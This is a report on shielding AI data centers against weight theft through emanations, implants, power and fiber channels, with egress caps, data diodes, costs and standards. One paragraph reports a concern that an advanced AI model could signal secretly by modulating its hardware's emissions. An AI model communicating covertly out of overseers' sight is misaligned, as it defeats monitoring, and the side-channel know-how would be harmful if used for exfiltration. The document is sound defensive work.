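| Inspection and supply control | The implant | One well-hidden device among thousands |
| Egress limits | Bulk transfer over the network | Short secrets; channels that bypass the network |

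An egress limit removes none of the four access conditions, but it belongs in the table because a spy who can download the weights over the network has no reason to come near the building.

### Heat, repairs and the shielded mixer

During the Second World War, the Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded mixer, the 131-A-1, partly because it ran hot and was hard to repair. According to NSA, the enclosure also limited access to the controls, and Bell couldn't supply the changes as a kit, so the Army would have had to send its mixers back for rebuilding.

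Shielded enclosures usually leak at the seams, the doors and the holes for power, cooling and data, rather than through the metal. According to MIRI, a millimeter of steel should weaken an 800-megahertz signal by more than 1,200 dB, far more than anyone needs.

Liquid cooling has removed the need for large air openings. TIA, a telecommunications industry association, describes AI racks that draw 132 kilowatts, and ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, expects megawatt racks in the future. To cool a 132-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to move about 11 cubic meters a second. At an air speed of 5 meters per second, that takes an opening of more than two square meters. Water that warms by the same amount only has to flow at about 3 liters a second, which fits through a pipe less than 5 centimeters across. ASHRAE reports that piping liquid directly to the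 chips is now the industry standard.

Trapped heat is therefore no longer a good reason to reject a shielded enclosure, at least if liquid removes most of it. Where a rack still needs air, MIRI suggests ducts with two right-angle bends and honeycomb meshes, whose metal cells let air through but are too narrow for the radio waves. MIRI still expects an AI rack's airflow, thick power cables and many fiber links to make the strictest shielding standards complicated to meet.

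Bell's other problems remain. Hardware at the largest sites fails daily, and a technician has to open the shield to repair it. Shielding added to an existing building typically provides only about 60 dB of attenuation, compared with 100 dB or better in a new one. In open air, that 40 dB difference would let a listener pick up the same signal from 100 times as far away.

### How much shielding is enough?

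In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for two layers of shielding. All equipment with network access to the protected models would stand in Red Zones, windowless rooms with radio shielding in the walls, floor and ceiling. Within these rooms, the systems that process the most valuable models would also sit in shielded racks built to NSA 94-106, a US specification. The draft gives the specification's requirement as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which would let through one ten-billionth of the power.

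Much less shielding would stop a listener who relies on accidental emissions. A spy with a 3-meter dish 500 meters away would need an estimated two months of recording without a shield, about 170 years with a 30 dB shield, and about 170,000 years with a 60 dB shield. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much shielding the racks must provide.

An implant with its own transmitter is harder to block. Suppose a one-watt transmitter sits inside a 100 dB shield, the spy has the same dish at the same distance, and the only noise is thermal. By a rough calculation, the channel could carry up to about 50 kilobits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in about five years. A second shield of 60 dB would cut that to about one bit every 20 seconds. Real rates would be lower, and a sensor inside the shield could easily detect a one-watt transmitter, but the calculation still supports using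 two layers of shielding, or one layer and a good search.

Thiergart and colleagues give another reason to shield the racks. They think an advanced AI model could communicate secretly by varying its own hardware's emissions, without anyone having to smuggle in a transmitter.

Shielding is even more effective against illumination because the beam has to cross it twice, so a 100 dB enclosure would weaken the returning signal by 200 dB. Shielding does little against magnetic fields that change very slowly. MIRI cites measurements in which a centimeter of copper had almost no effect on them below 200 hertz. These fields carry little data and fade within meters, so a guarded room is usually enough protection.

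### Filters for wires, water and light

Every copper wire that crosses a shield needs a filter, or it will carry signals out. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can learn anything from the power line. MIRI explains that a filter for a 60-hertz supply has to let through frequencies up to at least ten times that, or it will waste a lot of power. NSA's engineers had the same difficulty with rotor machines. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range.

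MIRI proposes adding noise to the cable. The defender generates the noise, so it can subtract it and still check for hidden signals, while a spy can't remove the noise. MIRI expects this to limit the leak through each cable to tens of bits a second. Across the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group, that could still add up to several kilobits a second. Engineers have demonstrated the subtraction in ordinary radios, but conditions in a high-voltage cable are different.

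Supplying racks with direct current might help. TIA reports that NVIDIA is proposing 800-volt direct current for racks above 132 kilowatts, because delivering a megawatt with today's technology would require huge copper conductors. A filter on a direct current line has no 60-hertz cycle to let through, so it could in principle block slower fluctuations too. Batteries or capacitors inside the shield would then have to supply the power for sudden changes in the GPUs' demand. Some racks already contain batteries for short outages.

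Cooling water can also conduct a signal. MIRI suggests electrically connecting the pipes to the enclosure wall and letting the water fall through air inside a tank, which breaks the continuous column of water.

Fiber doesn't conduct electricity, so power filters don't affect it. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened conduits with alarms for any fiber that carries traffic from the most sensitive systems out of a Red Zone. Ordinary rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but their draft extends it to encrypted traffic. A conduit keeps outsiders away from the fiber but doesn't stop altered equipment at one end from hiding extra data in the light. To prevent that, MIRI proposes converting the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and generating fresh light from it, which would discard any extra wavelengths. A self-contained group of racks that only runs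 models would need a handful of converters costing hundreds of dollars each. A group used for training would need hundreds of faster ones, with a total cost of up to several percent of the servers' price.

### Finding one implant among thousands

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NSA found the bugged typewriters in a similar way, by comparing them with machines known to be clean. But NSA had 44 typewriters to check, whereas a large campus has thousands of servers.

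MIRI gives a formula for checking a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the devices contain an implant and every inspection of a bugged device finds it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one server in a hundred has an implant, inspecting 300 servers gives a 95 percent chance of finding one. This suits MIRI's purpose of catching an owner who cheats on a large scale. A thief may need only one implant, because a single machine may be able to read all the weights. With one implant among 20,000 servers, inspecting 300 would give only a 1.5 percent chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to check 19,000 for a 95 percent chance.

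It may be more practical to limit what an implant can read. Under the draft, weights would stay encrypted on the connections between chips, and only the AI chip would decrypt them. An implant on a cable or in a server's management controller would then collect only encrypted data. Today's chips don't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that chip makers exclude physical attacks from those they promise to stop. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a company that wants them has to ask for them long before it buys the chips.

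The draft also limits opportunities to install an implant. Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone. Visiting repair staff would need a constant escort, so a large campus would need many escorts. The draft also bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices in Red Zones, which removes the easiest places to hide a bug.

### Caps and one-way links

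Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in small isolated networks (Weight Enclaves) with a hardware cap on outgoing data. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, because it makes the transfer too slow to be useful. They don't say how low the cap should be, and they warn that the method fails if the enclave's normal output is not much smaller than the model.

That condition is easier to meet for internal research than for a public service. If a terabyte must take at least a year to leave, the cap can be no higher than about 250 kilobits a second. At four bytes per token (a word or part of one), that allows about 8,000 tokens a second for the whole enclave. MIRI puts customer traffic for a large group of racks at several gigabits a second, thousands of times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by sending out only summaries or final results, without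 the model's intermediate reasoning.

A cap also makes it hard to train one model at several sites. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires companies to use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the cap. The drives become another target, because someone who steals one then needs only its key.

The cap on the network and the defenses against physical channels should also match, because capping the network at 250 kilobits a second achieves little if an implant can send a megabit a second over the power wiring.

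RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which would run finished models but not train them, also controls which way data flows. It uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data only one way. A common kind has a light source at one end of a fiber and only a detector at the other. Prompts could enter through one diode and answers leave through another, so nobody could send commands in through the outgoing link or draw data out through the incoming one. Malware could still hide data in the answers, so the outgoing link would also need a cap. The design also divides the site into separate parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between them.

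RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reaches a similar design by removing every step and feature a site could do without. The resulting site has no networking, few staff and tight control over what enters, and its users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding security controls to a general-purpose data center.

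This would make implants much harder to plant and use, because fewer people and parts would enter the building. But a diode controls only the links the owner knows about. A hidden fiber or an unfiltered power cable would bypass it.

### A price for the hardware

In May 2026, MIRI estimated the cost of holding all covert channels to a few kilobits a second. For a group of eight racks worth about $4 million each, the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. The steel for the enclosure would cost only a few hundred dollars. Power filters are probably the largest item. The range is wide partly because manufacturers mostly make these filters to order by hand, so their bulk price is hard to estimate.

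At 132 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts would supply about 1,500 racks. On MIRI's figures, the parts would cost about $7 million to $28 million, excluding guards and inspections, for racks worth about $6 billion. Taking ten racks apart could destroy about $40 million of equipment, more than the highest estimate for all the parts.

The estimate came from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system. It also doesn't cover the cost of meeting the SL5 draft, because MIRI uses cheaper enclosures and makes up the difference with radio jammers inside them. Limiting a hidden signal in a one-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit a second requires the signal to be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. MIRI counts both the enclosure and the jammer toward that figure. This makes sense if the receiver is in another jammed enclosure, as it would be if racks were secretly exchanging data. For a spy outside,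 the enclosure weakens the jamming as much as the signal, so the same equipment would give less protection than the calculation suggests.

MIRI also assumes a different adversary, the facility's owner, who has agreed to monitoring and would lose a great deal if caught even once. Fear of discovery deters a foreign intelligence service much less. The Soviets bugged the typewriters even after the Americans had found the Great Seal bug and the embassy microphones. But an owner who wants to protect the weights can guard and search the building without negotiating with anyone, which should make some of the work easier.

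A channel of a few kilobits a second would also still be fast enough to leak an encryption key in well under a second.

### What ordinary practice requires

Even the US military doesn't require emanation protection everywhere. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces a Defense Department checklist under which TEMPEST considerations apply at all overseas sites but only at selected sites in the continental United States. The main federal catalog of security controls includes one for emanations, but the protection depends on the information's security category or classification, so a company whose weights are not classified may not have to follow it.

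Guidance for AI data centers doesn't fill the gap yet. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards and best practices for these sites are lacking. Their draft covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. Most defenses against close access fall within the areas it leaves out. It does mention that some high-security sites can limit the data rate of the gateways in and out.

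The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It finds that the standards weren't designed for such sites, and that companies must either treat the site as an ordinary data center or improvise. It recommends adapting existing standards instead of writing new ones. Thiergart and colleagues have done this by writing their draft as an addition to the federal catalog.

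No AI company appears to have announced that it protects its data centers against emanations. This is weak evidence about what companies do, since they have good reason not to describe their defenses. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their contributions also don't show that either company has adopted the standard.

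### Is it worth paying for now?

The argument for waiting has a long history. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) called countermeasures very costly and estimated that the Defense Department spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on them, although nobody knew the total. It also found that the department had issued conflicting policy memos. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission (report posted by FAS) reviewed the protection of classified information, including TEMPEST. The commission concentrated on sites inside the United States, where the threat was lower and the potential savings were greatest.

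AI companies also have more basic weaknesses to fix. Perrigo reports that a former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that could have let a state steal weights. One remained unfixed after someone reported it on the company's internal messaging system. A company in that position would gain more from fixing its software than from buying shielded racks.

The argument for spending now is mostly that some defences take a long time to build. RAND argued in 2024 that adequate security could require far more investment than would otherwise happen, starting immediately. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would give the government and industry the option of SL5 protection if it becomes strategically important. Thiergart and colleagues want that option to exist by 2028 or 2029, with companies able to switch to full protection within six months. A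 company can change its network rules in that time, but it probably can't rebuild a data center or redesign a chip.

IAPS adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that companies are likely to invest too little in it because they don't bear the full cost of a theft. This underinvestment is a reason for governments to pay for security or require it, whatever the right amount of protection is.

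These positions are partly compatible because the defences differ so much in cost and timing. Shielded walls, cable routes and space for filters are hard to add later, and by MIRI's rough figures the hardware is cheap compared with the GPUs. The case for including them in new buildings that will hold the most valuable models is fairly strong, even though nobody has publicly shown that a spy can read weights from outside. The case for full 100 dB racks is weaker until someone measures what a working GPU hall emits. Isolating the network may cost much more than either, because the company gives up customers or slows its own research.
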